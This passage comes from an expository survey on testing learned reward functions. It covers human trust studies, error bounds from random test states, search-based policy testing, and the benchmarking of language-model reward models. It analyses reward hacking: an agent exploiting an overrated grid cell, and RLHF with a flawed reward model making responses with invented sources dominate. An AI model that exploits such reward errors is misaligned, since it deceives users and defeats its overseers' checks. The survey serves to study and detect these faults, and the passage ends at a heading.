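A person can also judge the agent directly. Huang and colleagues ran two experiments in which people saw an agent's own critical states and decided how much to trust it. They recruited the participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

The first experiment used the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Each of the 72 participants saw one of six descriptions of an agent. One description said only that the agent wins 95% of the time. The other five showed a few critical states put together by hand by the researchers. One set was correct, one lacked an important state, two included a state that shouldn't matter much, and one showed the agent moving the wrong way. Participants then rated the agent and said in which of six game situations they would take control.

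Participants who saw the wrong move trusted the agent less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help than those who saw the correct set. All three differences were highly significant (p < 0.0001, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the description had no effect). Neither a missing state nor a superfluous one significantly lowered any of the ratings. People who saw either fault took control somewhat more often, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

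Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, since it averaged 12 people per description. So it doesn't prove that people overlook missing states, but it gives a tester little reason to rely on people to notice them. This matters because a learned reward often fails by leaving something out, as R2 does with lone dogs.

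Participants were also overcautious. Almost half of those who saw the correct set still took control in critical situations like the ones they had seen the agent handle well.

The second experiment compared two neural-network policies for highway driving. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 time steps, while the other had trained for 3,000 and crashed about once every 640. Despite the similar crash rates, the weaker policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Each of the 60 participants saw both policies either in ten critical states, in random states or in a one-minute recording. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in various scenes.

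| What participants saw | More likely to take control from the weaker policy? |
|---|---|
| Critical states | Yes (p = 0.001) |
| Random states | No significant difference |
| One-minute recording | No significant difference |

Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. Participants who saw critical states did agree significantly more with the better policy's choice of critical states than with the weaker policy's (p = 0.01).

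People who saw critical states distinguished the two policies better than the other two groups did, but they were also less likely to take control from either one. They trusted the weaker policy more than the other groups did, even though it failed in simple traffic. A tester who sees only one agent has no better one to compare it with, so they might approve a weak agent.

Both experiments tested how people judge policies, not the rewards behind them.

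### Judging an explanation of a reward

There is much less evidence on how well people judge a reward function from an explanation. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) reviews earlier experiments. In one, participants rated how helpful, sociable and intelligent a robot seemed when it explained its reward. Another used a simple strategy game to compare saliency maps with bars that split the reward into its parts. Sanneman and Shah found no experiment that compared a broad range of explanations in several tasks, and no comprehensive way to measure whether a person has understood a reward.

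Helpfulness ratings are a poor substitute for such a measure. A tester might find a clear explanation of R2 very helpful and still fail to notice that the car ignores lone dogs.

A newer study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), had people choose between reward functions and recorded how long they took and how often they chose one that improved the agent's policy. In some conditions they also saw a score for how well each function agreed with a person's ranking of trajectories. Of the participants, 64% said they least liked the condition that showed only the reward function. One of them said they had to look at the function and guess what would happen. Another said the trajectories contained all the necessary information but could be very hard and slow to work through on paper.

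The study suggests that a tester should see examples of behaviour alongside the numbers. The score only measures how well the function fits the rankings a person has already given. All four candidate rewards for the self-driving car would get the same score on the recorded scenes.

Whether an explanation helps may depend on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) examined explanations for other kinds of decision. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations offered little that they couldn't work out themselves, but all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when they were detecting deception. The paper recommends running a pilot without explanations to find out what information people lack. For the car, testers could first see the scene with the person and dogs and predict what the car would do about a lone dog. If most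 of them predict wrongly, the explanation should show how much weight the dog has on its own.

None of these studies reports how often people approve a wrong reward after reading a feature attribution. REVEALE depends on this error rate, but Mahmud and colleagues' experiments don't provide it either.

### Measuring the testers with planted faults

Planting faults is the best way to find out how many a tester would catch. In *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) took 112 versions of standard programs that train agents and put bugs in half of them. Each version trained six agents on two simple control tasks, producing 672 recordings of behaviour. Three people with computer science degrees spent at least six hours in total judging the recordings. A version failed if any of its six recordings looked abnormal.

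The experts caught 38 of the 56 faulty programs but also failed 38 of the 56 correct ones. Their verdicts were right exactly half the time, no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues note that the experts did beat chance on a measure that covers a range of stricter and more lenient thresholds. Some of the planted bugs may also have had little visible effect on behaviour.

The rule for combining the recordings probably explains part of the poor result. If an expert wrongly rejects 17% of normal recordings, and the errors are independent, a correct program has a 67% chance of having at least one of its six recordings rejected. The same problem affects any test that an agent fails after a single objection. A longer test catches more faults but also gives the tester more chances to reject a good agent by mistake.

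To apply the method to learned rewards, the organiser can mix explanations of correct rewards with explanations of deliberately altered ones, without telling the testers which is which. For the car, R3 would be the correct reward, and R1, R2 and R4 would be the planted faults. The correct rewards are essential, because otherwise a tester who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Some of the faults should be subtle. Even a tester who catches 20 out of 20 planted faults may miss up to about 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence, and the test doesn't measure how well they catch other kinds of faults.

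### Using several testers

Several testers can catch more faults than one, but the effect depends on how the organiser combines their verdicts. Suppose each tester catches 60% of faulty rewards, wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, and makes errors independently of the others.

| Rule | Faulty rewards caught | Good rewards rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One tester decides | 60% | 20% |
| Any of three testers can reject | 94% | 49% |
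| Two of three testers must reject | 65% | 10% |

If false passes are the main concern, any objection should lead to a closer look, but not to immediate rejection. The organiser can ask the agent about the disputed state, which will often show whether the objection is correct.

Testers who share a blind spot do not make independent errors, so it helps to choose people who look for different things. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) asked seven graduate students to write rules that the predictions of a game-playing agent should never break. One rule was that the agent should predict no chance of winning where its base has been destroyed. One student wrote 41 usable rules but concentrated on a narrow set of features, while another wrote only 13 that covered 10 of the 15 kinds of rule the researchers identified.

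The students had a 30-minute tutorial and worked for the rest of a two-hour session. Of their 126 rules, 98 were always true, 12 were usually true and 16 were wrong. People with some training can therefore write many useful rules, but someone should check a rule before failing an agent for breaking it.

### Asking what is missing

The Pong experiment suggests that testers respond strongly to a wrong action and only weakly, if at all, to a missing state. An organiser can therefore turn missing states into visible actions. Before the testers see anything from the agent, each of them writes down the situations in which its choice matters most. The organiser compares these lists with the agent's own critical states and checks what the agent would do in every situation missing from its list. If a tester has listed a lone dog, the testers will now see that the car with reward R2 would drive on.

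The order matters because people who have seen the agent's list may assume it is complete. Huang and colleagues also suggest showing people additional states to correct wrong guesses about what else the agent treats as critical.

The same approach works for feature attributions. The tester first lists which features should affect the reward, and in which direction, and which should have no effect. For the scene with a person and dogs, the tester might write that the person and the dogs are each reason enough to stop, and that a plastic bag is not. The tester then compares this list with the agent's explanation. A low attribution for the dogs is easier to notice if the tester has written down that dogs matter.

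Preference questions can include a similar check. After each comparison, the organiser can ask whether both trajectories lacked anything that matters to the choice. If a tester mentions stray dogs, the organiser can add a pair of trajectories that includes a stray dog. The organiser should also look at the repeated questions before the computer removes them as duplicates. If a tester often gives different answers to the same question, the test needs a higher ε or a tester who is surer of their preferences.

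## What the untested states can hide

Even after testers add the situations they think are missing, almost every state remains untested. What testers can infer about these states from a pass depends on how they chose the states they tested.

### What random passes support

Suppose the tester draws cells at random, with replacement, from the 10,000-cell island. If a share p of the cells has a wrong reward, n questions miss all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit in the table is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. If the true share were any larger, the test would find no wrong rewards less than one time in 20.

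| Random cells, all passed | Upper limit on the share of wrong cells (95% confidence) | Number of cells | Chance of a clean result if 0.5% of cells are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 487 | 74% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 | 22% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 49 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | About 3 in 10 million |

The limit assumes that the tester counts every answer. If one of the 60 cells fails, the limit rises to 7.7%. A tester who corrects that cell, asks again and reports 60 passes would be hiding the failure. The limit also assumes that the tester recognises every wrong answer. If they recognise only 60% of wrong answers, the limit on the share of wrong cells after 60 passes is about 8%.

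The limit applies to the list of states the tester samples from. If the list comes from recorded drives, the limit is a share of the recorded driving time. A junction that takes up two seconds of every hour makes up 0.06% of the recorded states, and a random sample of 60 states has about a 3% chance of including it.

Testing chosen states may reveal a serious fault much sooner, but passing those tests supports a claim about other states only with an additional assumption. The linear theory's assumption of shared features is one example. Another is that errors are at least as common in critical states as elsewhere. If so, 60 passes on randomly drawn critical states would put an upper bound of 4.9% on the share of errors across all states. But this second assumption may be false for a learned reward, since people tend to collect more data on situations they consider important.

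### One overrated cell

Even a limit of 0.1% is little help in predicting how the agent will behave, because the agent does not visit states at random. It heads for the states that its reward function rates most highly, including any rated too highly.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the learned reward is right in 9,999 cells of the island. It is wrong only in one white cell at the edge of the grid, where it gives +1 instead of −1. The agent can stay in that cell forever by walking into the edge, for a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while the goal is worth only 50.

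If a white cell is d dry steps from the overrated cell and g dry steps from the goal, the agent values the two plans as follows:

- Going to the overrated cell and staying there is worth −100 + 200 × 0.99^d.
- Going to the goal is worth −100 + 150 × 0.99^g.

The agent therefore chooses the goal only if the goal is at least 29 steps closer than the overrated cell. If the overrated cell is within 25 steps of the goal on open land, the agent never walks to the goal. From a cell next to the goal, the best policy gets 48.5 under the intended reward, while this agent gets −100.

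A random sample of 60 reward questions misses the overrated cell with probability 0.994. Questions about actions work better here because the fault affects the agent's choices far from that cell. If the overrated cell is 25 steps west of the goal, the agent heads west in many of the roughly 2,500 cells between them. If it chooses the wrong action in 1,000 of these cells, 60 random action questions miss them all with probability 0.002.

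Underrating a cell usually does less harm. If the agent wrongly avoids one white cell on its route, it takes two extra steps to walk around the cell, which lowers its total reward by at most about 3. Underrating is worse if there is no way around the cell or if the cell is the goal.

An average error hides this difference, since an error of 2 in the overrated cell averages only 0.0002 over the whole island. A more useful check counts overrated and underrated states separately, as Mahmud and colleagues did for states their agents had not seen in training. They divided the states at the median of the intended reward and compared this ranking with the learned one. Rewards learned from trajectories alone often overrated or underrated the new states, and feedback on explanations made the ranking much more accurate. But comparison with the median is coarse, and one overrated cell in 10,000 would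 hardly affect it.

### How accurate the reward has to be

The test with two artificial environments relies on Brown and colleagues' Lemma 2. If the learned reward is within ε(1 − γ)/2 of the intended reward in every state, a rational agent loses at most ε in every environment with the same states and intended reward.

For ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, the permitted error is 0.005, or 1/20,000 of the range between water and the goal. The overrated cell's error is 400 times that large.

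No looser limit would work in every environment. Suppose the agent can stay forever in one of two rooms, and the intended reward per step is 0.01 in one and 0 in the other. If the learned reward is 0.005 in both, the error in each room is exactly at the limit. The agent is then indifferent between the rooms and may choose the worse one, losing 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, which equals ε.

In a particular environment, much larger errors may be harmless. On the island, the agent stays in an edge cell next to the goal only if the cell's learned reward is above 0.5, so an error of 1.4 there would not stop it from reaching the goal. Fifty steps from the goal, a reward above about −0.08 is enough to make the agent stay, because taking that small penalty forever is better for it than losing 1 per step on the way to a distant goal. A tester who looks only for positive rewards in the wrong places would miss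 a slightly negative reward there.

The lemma requires the limit to hold in every state. The linear theory can establish this if its assumptions hold, but a random sample cannot. Each cell of the island has exactly one colour, so if each of the three weights is within 0.005 of the intended one, the limit holds in all 10,000 cells. The tester has to put both rewards on the same scale before comparing them.

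### Test states that misrepresent the environment

Test states, whether random or chosen, usually come from the agent's training data and may differ from the states it will encounter later.

#### Features that always occur together

In Mahmud and colleagues' WaterWorld, the water is always in the same places during training, and the standard learning method often learned to penalize the location instead of the surface. A simplified version with two features shows why a test on the same map can't detect this error. The first feature, with weight u, is 1 on water. The second, with weight v, is 1 in a fixed strip of cells that is always under water in the training data. The intended weights are u = −50 and v = 0.

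Every recorded cell has the same value for both features, so a reward question in the strip reveals only the sum u + v. All three of these agents answer −50:

| u (water) | v (strip) | Water somewhere else | The strip after it dries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0 | −50 | 0 |
| 0 | −50 | 0 | −50 |
| −100 | +50 | −100 | +50 |

If the water moves, the second agent wades through it without penalty, and the third wants to stay on the dried-out strip forever.

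In the recorded cells one feature duplicates the other, so one question seems enough for the pair, judging by the rank of the feature matrix. But dropping a duplicate is safe only for the states in the matrix. A tester who wants a wider result should calculate the rank from all the states the agent might meet, including unrecorded ones.

#### States that only a misaligned agent reaches

Recorded data show where people or earlier agents went. If they had no reason to visit the overrated cell, it may not appear in the data. But an agent that reaches the cell in 20 steps and then stays there spends 98% of a 1,000-step run on it. A low error rate in the recorded states therefore doesn't imply a low error rate in the states the new agent will visit.

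Testing states along the best policy's route has the same problem. It shows whether the agent stays on the route, but gives little evidence of what the agent would do after leaving it.

#### A changed environment

A wrong reward can be harmless until the environment changes. Suppose the overrated cell is on a rock at the edge of the grid, separated from the main island by a channel of water two cells wide. As long as the goal is within 42 steps of the nearest shore, the agent would lose more reward by crossing the channel than it would gain on the rock. It therefore walks to the goal from every dry cell of the main island and passes any test of its actions there. If someone builds a bridge over the channel, the agent crosses it and stays on the rock.

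A reward question about the rock would have revealed the fault before the bridge existed. So reward questions can cover future environments that action questions cannot, as long as the states stay the same. Neither kind of question helps with a state that the tester's features can't describe, such as ice on an island whose only features are green, white and blue.

### What explanations at familiar states reveal

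Mahmud and colleagues claim that explanations at familiar states let a tester infer how the agent will behave in many new ones. Brown and colleagues' tests can also check situations outside training when they recover the reward weights, though Mahmud and colleagues criticize the tests as limited to training situations.

The criticism is correct for preference questions if all the trajectories come from the training data. In LavaLand, the weight for lava would then have a coefficient of zero in every inequality, so an agent with a weight of +100 for lava would pass every such test.

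But preference tests don't have to use recorded trajectories. Brown and colleagues let the tester invent them, including ones that no sensible policy would produce. Comparing a route across lava with one across grass would expose the agent. The tester has to think of lava, though, whereas a gradient explanation shows lava's weight even if the tester never thought to check it. Explanations have this advantage only if lava is on the list of features.

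The claim about new situations is exactly true for weighted sums, but it can fail for neural networks. Suppose n measures the snow on the road from 0 to 1, and a network has learned the intended reward for stopping, minus 2 × max(0, n − 0.5). All the recorded drives were on clear roads, where n = 0. At every recorded state, the reward is right, its gradient matches the intended one, and snow gets zero attribution. On a fully snow-covered road, the extra term is −1 and cancels the reward for stopping for a lone dog. LIME would detect the problem only if it sampled states with n above 0.5, and it may not if it samples only near the recorded states.

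Explanations at familiar states can therefore reveal that the agent relies on the wrong feature among those recorded, but they can't reveal an effect that begins only outside the recorded range. The experiments with neural networks tested only the first kind of fault. Their large improvements support the claim for such faults but are not evidence about cases like the snow.

The experiments also measured how well the agents did after repair, but not whether a tester who saw an explanation at a familiar state could predict a failure in a new one. An experiment could measure this by asking testers for predictions before any repair and then running the agent in the new states.

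### Adding states to the test

The simplest remedy is to combine chosen and random states. With 360 questions, a tester might ask about 60 critical states and 300 random ones. If the random states reveal no errors, the overall error rate is probably below about 1%. The tester can use the critical states to look for errors with serious consequences. The tester should draw the random states before seeing any results and report the two parts separately.

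To include rare situations, the tester can also divide the list into types and draw some states from each, such as 15 states from each of 20 types. But if all 15 states from a type pass, the tester can be 95% confident only that the share of errors within that type is at most 18%. For all 20 limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each limit has to rise to 33%.

People can also write tests for types of situation missing from the list. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues did this for Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. They looked for unusual situations in which the right behaviour is clear, such as several onions lying on the counters, a stubborn partner, or a partner who has stopped playing. They then probed trained agents to find what the tests missed, and added more tests.

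None of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65% on these tests, and the scores were only weakly related to average reward. For example, training from more varied starting positions lowered the average reward but improved the test score. Knott and colleagues point out that such tests can't guarantee full coverage, because people still have to think of the situations to test.

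Another remedy is to test the agent in the states it visits. The tester lets the agent plan with its learned reward in a simulator and draws test states from its runs. In the island example, 98% of these states are the overrated cell, so the tester will probably find it with the first question. After a repair, the agent may head for the next overrated state, so the tester has to run the agent again and draw new states. If there are ten overrated cells, this could take ten rounds.

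If querying the agent's learned reward takes little compute, a computer can also list the states with the highest learned rewards for the tester to check. On the island, the goal would come first and the overrated cell second. This finds large errors without running the agent, but it misses a cell where a small penalty keeps the agent in place. If the states are continuous, the list may also include combinations of features that never occur.

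### Searching for failures

Software testers often have a computer search for inputs that make a program fail. Researchers have adapted this approach to reinforcement learning, mostly to test policies. A failure in such a test shows that the agent behaves badly, but its reward may not be the cause.

#### Dangerous states along a successful route

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, by Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, applies this idea to agents that play Super Mario Bros. A search program tries sequences of actions until it completes the task, going back to try something else whenever it reaches an unsafe state. The search finds boundary states, in which the agent can still avoid failure but at least one action can make failure certain. A state just before a pit could be one.

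The test puts the agent in each boundary state, or a few steps before or after it, and lets it play on for a fixed number of steps. The agent fails if it reaches an unsafe state in that time. A more thorough version first forces the agent through every combination of its last few actions. With four actions and combinations of three, this gives 64 tests per boundary state.

The search doesn't need access to the agent or a complete model of the game. But it collects boundary states along only one successful route, so an agent that takes another route may meet dangers the test doesn't cover.

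Random events can also cause the search to miss states. If every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 10%, Tappler and colleagues calculate that the search must repeat each action 22 times to reach 90% confidence. This is the confidence of seeing any one outcome, though they describe it as the confidence of seeing all possible states. If a state can be reached only through five outcomes in a row that each have a 10% probability, the search finds it with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

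#### Importance-driven testing

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, argue that search-based tests provide no assurance when they find nothing, because they lack a proper measure of coverage. Their own method can classify every state as safe or unsafe while asking for the policy's action in only some of them. It requires a model of the environment, a precise safety rule, and a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The computer then repeats these steps:

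1. It calculates the highest and lowest probability of staying safe from each state, allowing the policy to take any action in states it has not yet asked about.
2. It marks a state as safe if even the lowest probability is high enough, and as unsafe if even the highest is too low.
3. It ranks the states by how much the choice of action there can change the highest probability.
4. It asks what the policy does in the top-ranked states and removes the other actions from the model.

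Suppose the rule is to stay dry, and the only water on the 10,000-cell island is a square pond of 10 by 10 cells. The choice of action matters most in the 40 cells that border the pond. If the agent avoids the water in all 40, it can't get wet starting from any of the 9,900 dry cells, whatever it does elsewhere. If it steps into the water from one of them, that cell is unsafe, and the next round of testing covers the cells from which the agent could walk to it.

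In a small grid with lava and slippery tiles, the method classified all 196 states after asking about 33. Choosing the questions at random required asking about nearly every state. The method found that a policy trained from a single starting position was unsafe in 51 states, while a policy trained from random starting positions was safe wherever safety was possible.

The method was also used to test drone policies that earlier work had designed to be safe, in a model with 25,517 states. With the second-strongest wind, it found 15 states from which the policy was unsafe although a safe course existed, and with the strongest wind it found 775. A random sample of 60 states would miss all 15 with probability 0.97.

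The guarantee holds only for the model, and the real wind may still cause failures that the model doesn't include. It also covers only the safety rule, so an agent that walks in circles on dry land forever would pass the pond test. Pranger and colleagues describe a version that calculates bounds on total reward instead. A tester who has the intended reward written down could use this version to check whether the policy is within ε of the best achievable value in every state.

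For large problems, the researchers group similar states and test only some of each group. In a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, they tested 20% of each group and needed up to five times fewer tests. But this version no longer guarantees safety, because it marks a whole group as safe if all the tested states pass. In a group of 25 states with one unsafe state, testing five misses the unsafe one 80% of the time. With three unsafe states, testing five still misses all of them about half the time. The method can also be too strict, since one failure marks the whole group as unsafe.

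#### Varying the environment

A test can vary the environment as well as the state. In *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) generate thousands of environments and tasks, and use a separate planner to check which tasks are possible. The method attributes a failure to the agent only if the planner completes the same task.

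In one domain, the agent had to cross grids with lava. Of 10,000 random layouts, about 3,185 had a safe route. An agent trained with the original reward succeeded on all of these, while an agent whose reward had no penalty for lava failed on about 2,138, or two thirds. The second agent would therefore pass a test of three random layouts with a safe route only about 4% of the time, but it would always pass a test on training data without lava.

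The test didn't identify the cause. An agent with the right penalty but no way to perceive lava failed on the same number of layouts, as did an agent with both faults. In another domain, the original agent failed 263 times, while one with a deliberately altered reward failed 125 times. This comparison is doubtful because another table in the paper lists only about 54 failures for the original agent in the same domain.

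Mehta and colleagues choose the environments by dividing the range of each setting into equal intervals and sampling from every interval. This covers the range of each setting but not every combination of settings. For example, if two tests vary whether a person and a dog are present, one may show an empty road and the other a person with a dog. The tests then include both values of each feature but never a dog without a person. More tests make such gaps less likely, but each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations. In four of the five domains, the tests covered less than 1% of the possible combinations of intervals.

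#### Reusing tests for other agents

Searching for failures takes a lot of computation, so reusing the tests would help. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) run a set of different policies on each candidate test. They keep tests that many policies fail but at least one passes, and group them by the behaviour they cause to keep the collection varied. These tests exposed more weaknesses than tests selected with a single policy.

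Requiring at least one policy to pass each test removes impossible tests, but it can also remove the most important ones. If all the policies learned from drives in which dogs never appear alone, they may all fail to stop for a lone dog. Betten and colleagues' method would then discard this test as if it were impossible. A separate planner, like the one Mehta and colleagues use, could show that stopping is possible, so the test would stay.

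#### Testing the policy and the reward

Policy tests also find faults that questions about the reward miss, such as poor planning, but their results apply to only one policy. Mahmud and colleagues intend the learned reward for use in several environments, and each may require a new policy. The tester has to repeat the tests for each new policy, even if the reward has not changed. To find out whether the reward caused a failure, the tester can ask the agent for the learned reward in the states along the failed route and compare it with the intended reward, or judge the agent's explanation there. If the reward is right in those states and along the better route, the fault probably lies in the planning.

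## Checking the reward models of language models

Chatbot developers often train their models with a learned reward function called a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for the response. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the one that a person or an automated judge preferred. The formula is the same as for ranked trajectories, with scores in place of total rewards.

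Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This method leaves the language model unchanged.

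### Ranked responses as test states

For a language model, a state is a prompt together with a response. The counterpart of a test state is a prompt with two or more responses whose correct order people have checked. The reward model passes if it scores the best response highest. All the responses must answer the same prompt, because the formula depends only on score differences within a prompt.

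The idea of asking about a few hard cases carries over from the earlier tests, but most of the mathematics does not:

- Nobody has a list of the features. The network computes thousands of unnamed ones, so the small question counts for linear rewards with shared features do not apply.
- Nobody can list the states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens.
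- Nobody can compute an action gap over all responses. A tester can estimate it from a sample, but 16 responses have only a 0.16% chance of including a kind that the model writes once in 10,000 times.

The people who build a test therefore have to guess where reward models are likely to go wrong.

### How RewardBench 2 works

*RewardBench* (2024) pairs each prompt with one preferred and one rejected response. Its prompts later appeared in training data. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the second version of one popular training set, with about 80,000 pairs, leaves out 4,957 pairs that overlapped with the benchmark.

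*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to *RewardBench*. About 70% of its prompts are unreleased questions that real users had asked chatbots. The researchers sorted them by topic with classifiers and by hand, and made sure none overlapped with twenty common tests of language models. They started with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865. Most prompts have one right response and three wrong ones, drawn mainly from a pool of 20 language models. The last column of the table gives the scores of the leading reward model in their 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

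| Domain | Prompts | What the right response does | How the researchers checked it | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models had to agree; people checked samples | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program checked the rule, and people checked the quality | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Gives the correct answer | Majority vote among model answers, then people checked every example | 77.6 |
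| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as appropriate | A language model applied written criteria, then people checked every example | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question the user asked | People checked the method but not every example | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | People checked the examples | 81.2 |

People therefore checked every example in four domains, which contain 895 of the 1,865 prompts. In the factuality domain, the researchers discarded the examples on which the two language models disagreed, about 30% of the total. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many of the hardest cases.

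In every domain except Ties, the reward model gets a point if it scores the right response highest of the four, so guessing earns 25%. If a reward model scored the right response above each wrong one with probability 0.9, and its errors were independent, it would get the point 73% of the time. A typical Ties prompt asks for a color of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer, with a wider gap between correct and wrong answers than among the correct ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt, because Ties has fewer prompts.

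The leading reward model averaged 84.1. General language models acting as judges scored lower, with 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.5 for Claude Opus 4. Newer results cover only parts of the benchmark or change its format. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports that its own reward model scored 55.0 on precise instructions and the best of the other models it tested scored 41.9, both below the 66.3 in the table.

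*R-Align* splits each prompt into three pairs and leaves out Ties. In this easier format, where guessing earns 50%, versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 91.6% and 93.4%. An untrained judge with 8 billion parameters scored 82.7%, so the pairs no longer separate strong models well. The original format leaves more room for improvement, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page, which covers 188 tested systems, lists the benchmark as not saturated.

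### Faults that a good average hides

Another benchmark, RM-Bench, tests whether a reward model scores polish above substance. It includes weaker responses restyled to look more polished (*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, 2026). *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 ranked 88.9% of the easy pairs correctly but only 42.1% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The same model averaged 75.3 on RewardBench 2, among the better results there. The fault is avoidable, since a later Skywork model ranked 93.5% of the hard pairs correctly.

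Removing such a fault can make a reward model less accurate on other comparisons. *Patterning in Practice* altered the training of another reward model to reduce its bias toward polish, and the model's accuracy on hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 52.6%. But its accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 82.0%, perhaps because the more polished response in an easy pair is often also the better one.

Test prompts may also be simpler than the tasks that language models now perform. *RubricBench* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, for largely keeping outdated or trivial instructions. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) uses long research reports instead. One older reward model picked the better of two reports 60.5% of the time. It put four reports in the right order 24.2% of the time, compared with 4.2% for guessing.

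### Two reward models with equal accuracy

Suppose two reward models, A and B, each rank 90% of 1,000 test pairs correctly. In ten of the pairs, one response cites an invented source. The other 990 pairs compare a sound response with a weak one. A makes all 100 of its errors in those 990 pairs. B makes 90 errors there and also ranks the response with the invented source higher in all ten of the other pairs.

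RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a penalty of strength λ, the ideally trained model gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/λ), where r is the response's score. The table uses λ = 0.5 and assumes that the errors in ordinary pairs cancel out.

| Response | Share before training | Intended reward | Score from A | Score from B | Share after training with A | Share after training with B |
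|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 94.7% | 14.7% |
| Weak | 29% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented source | 1% | −1 | −1 | 4 | 0.02% | 84.5% |

Training with B makes the rare response the usual one, just as an agent heads for a cell that its reward function overrates. The average score from B rises from 0.74 to 3.53, while the average intended reward falls from 0.69 to −0.70. Training with A raises the average intended reward to 0.95.

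Best-of-N sampling does much less damage than training. If the original language model writes 16 responses, there is a 15% chance that at least one invents a source, in which case B picks it. A reward model can therefore be tolerable for choosing among responses even if training a language model with it would be disastrous.

Real training may stop before it reaches the ideal result. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse how the probabilities change during training. In their simplest case, training pushes each response up or down in proportion to its current probability times the difference between its score and the average score. At the start, B pushes sound responses up by 0.70 × 0.26 = 0.18 and invented sources by only 0.01 × 3.26 = 0.03. Sound responses therefore gain more at first, and invented sources take over only if training continues long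 enough.

Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable responses hardly affect a training run of fixed length. The probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer. The proof assumes a single prompt and a simplified language model. In a real network, training on one prompt also changes the responses to others, so a rare behavior may spread in ways the proof does not cover.

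Some errors in a reward model can even help training. If a mediocre response is more probable than the best one, training may get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. A reward model that underrates that response avoids this, although it would score lower on a benchmark.

### Do test scores predict training results?

Malik and colleagues tested both uses of a reward model. For best-of-N sampling, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing tests, and 113 reward models each picked their favourites. The quality of these picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 scores. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a straight line, 0 that they have no such relationship, and −1 that one falls as the other rises.)

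For RLHF, they trained the same language model with 17 reward models. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Four of the runs show how the results differ:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu, high score | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu, moderate score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
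| Built on Tulu, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at picking responses, but training with it produced almost no improvement. In the published figures, the correlation between benchmark score and the result after PPO is 0.72 across all 17 runs, but −0.72 when the three reward models trained on reversed preferences are excluded. The benchmark therefore identifies very bad reward models but does not help choose among decent ones.

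Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to a mismatch between the reward model and the language model. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model but were trained differently afterward. Using prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on also reduced the gains. The researchers reported the best checkpoint of each run, so these figures would not show a collapse late in training.

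Other comparisons also disagree about how much a benchmark can predict. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top reward models and their training results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared rankings on three benchmarks that test whether responses suit individual users. Its own benchmark predicted results best, but the rank correlation was only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with results after PPO training.

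Shang and colleagues modified the accuracy measure to give more weight to errors they expected to harm training. Their versions usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Scores that are too close together

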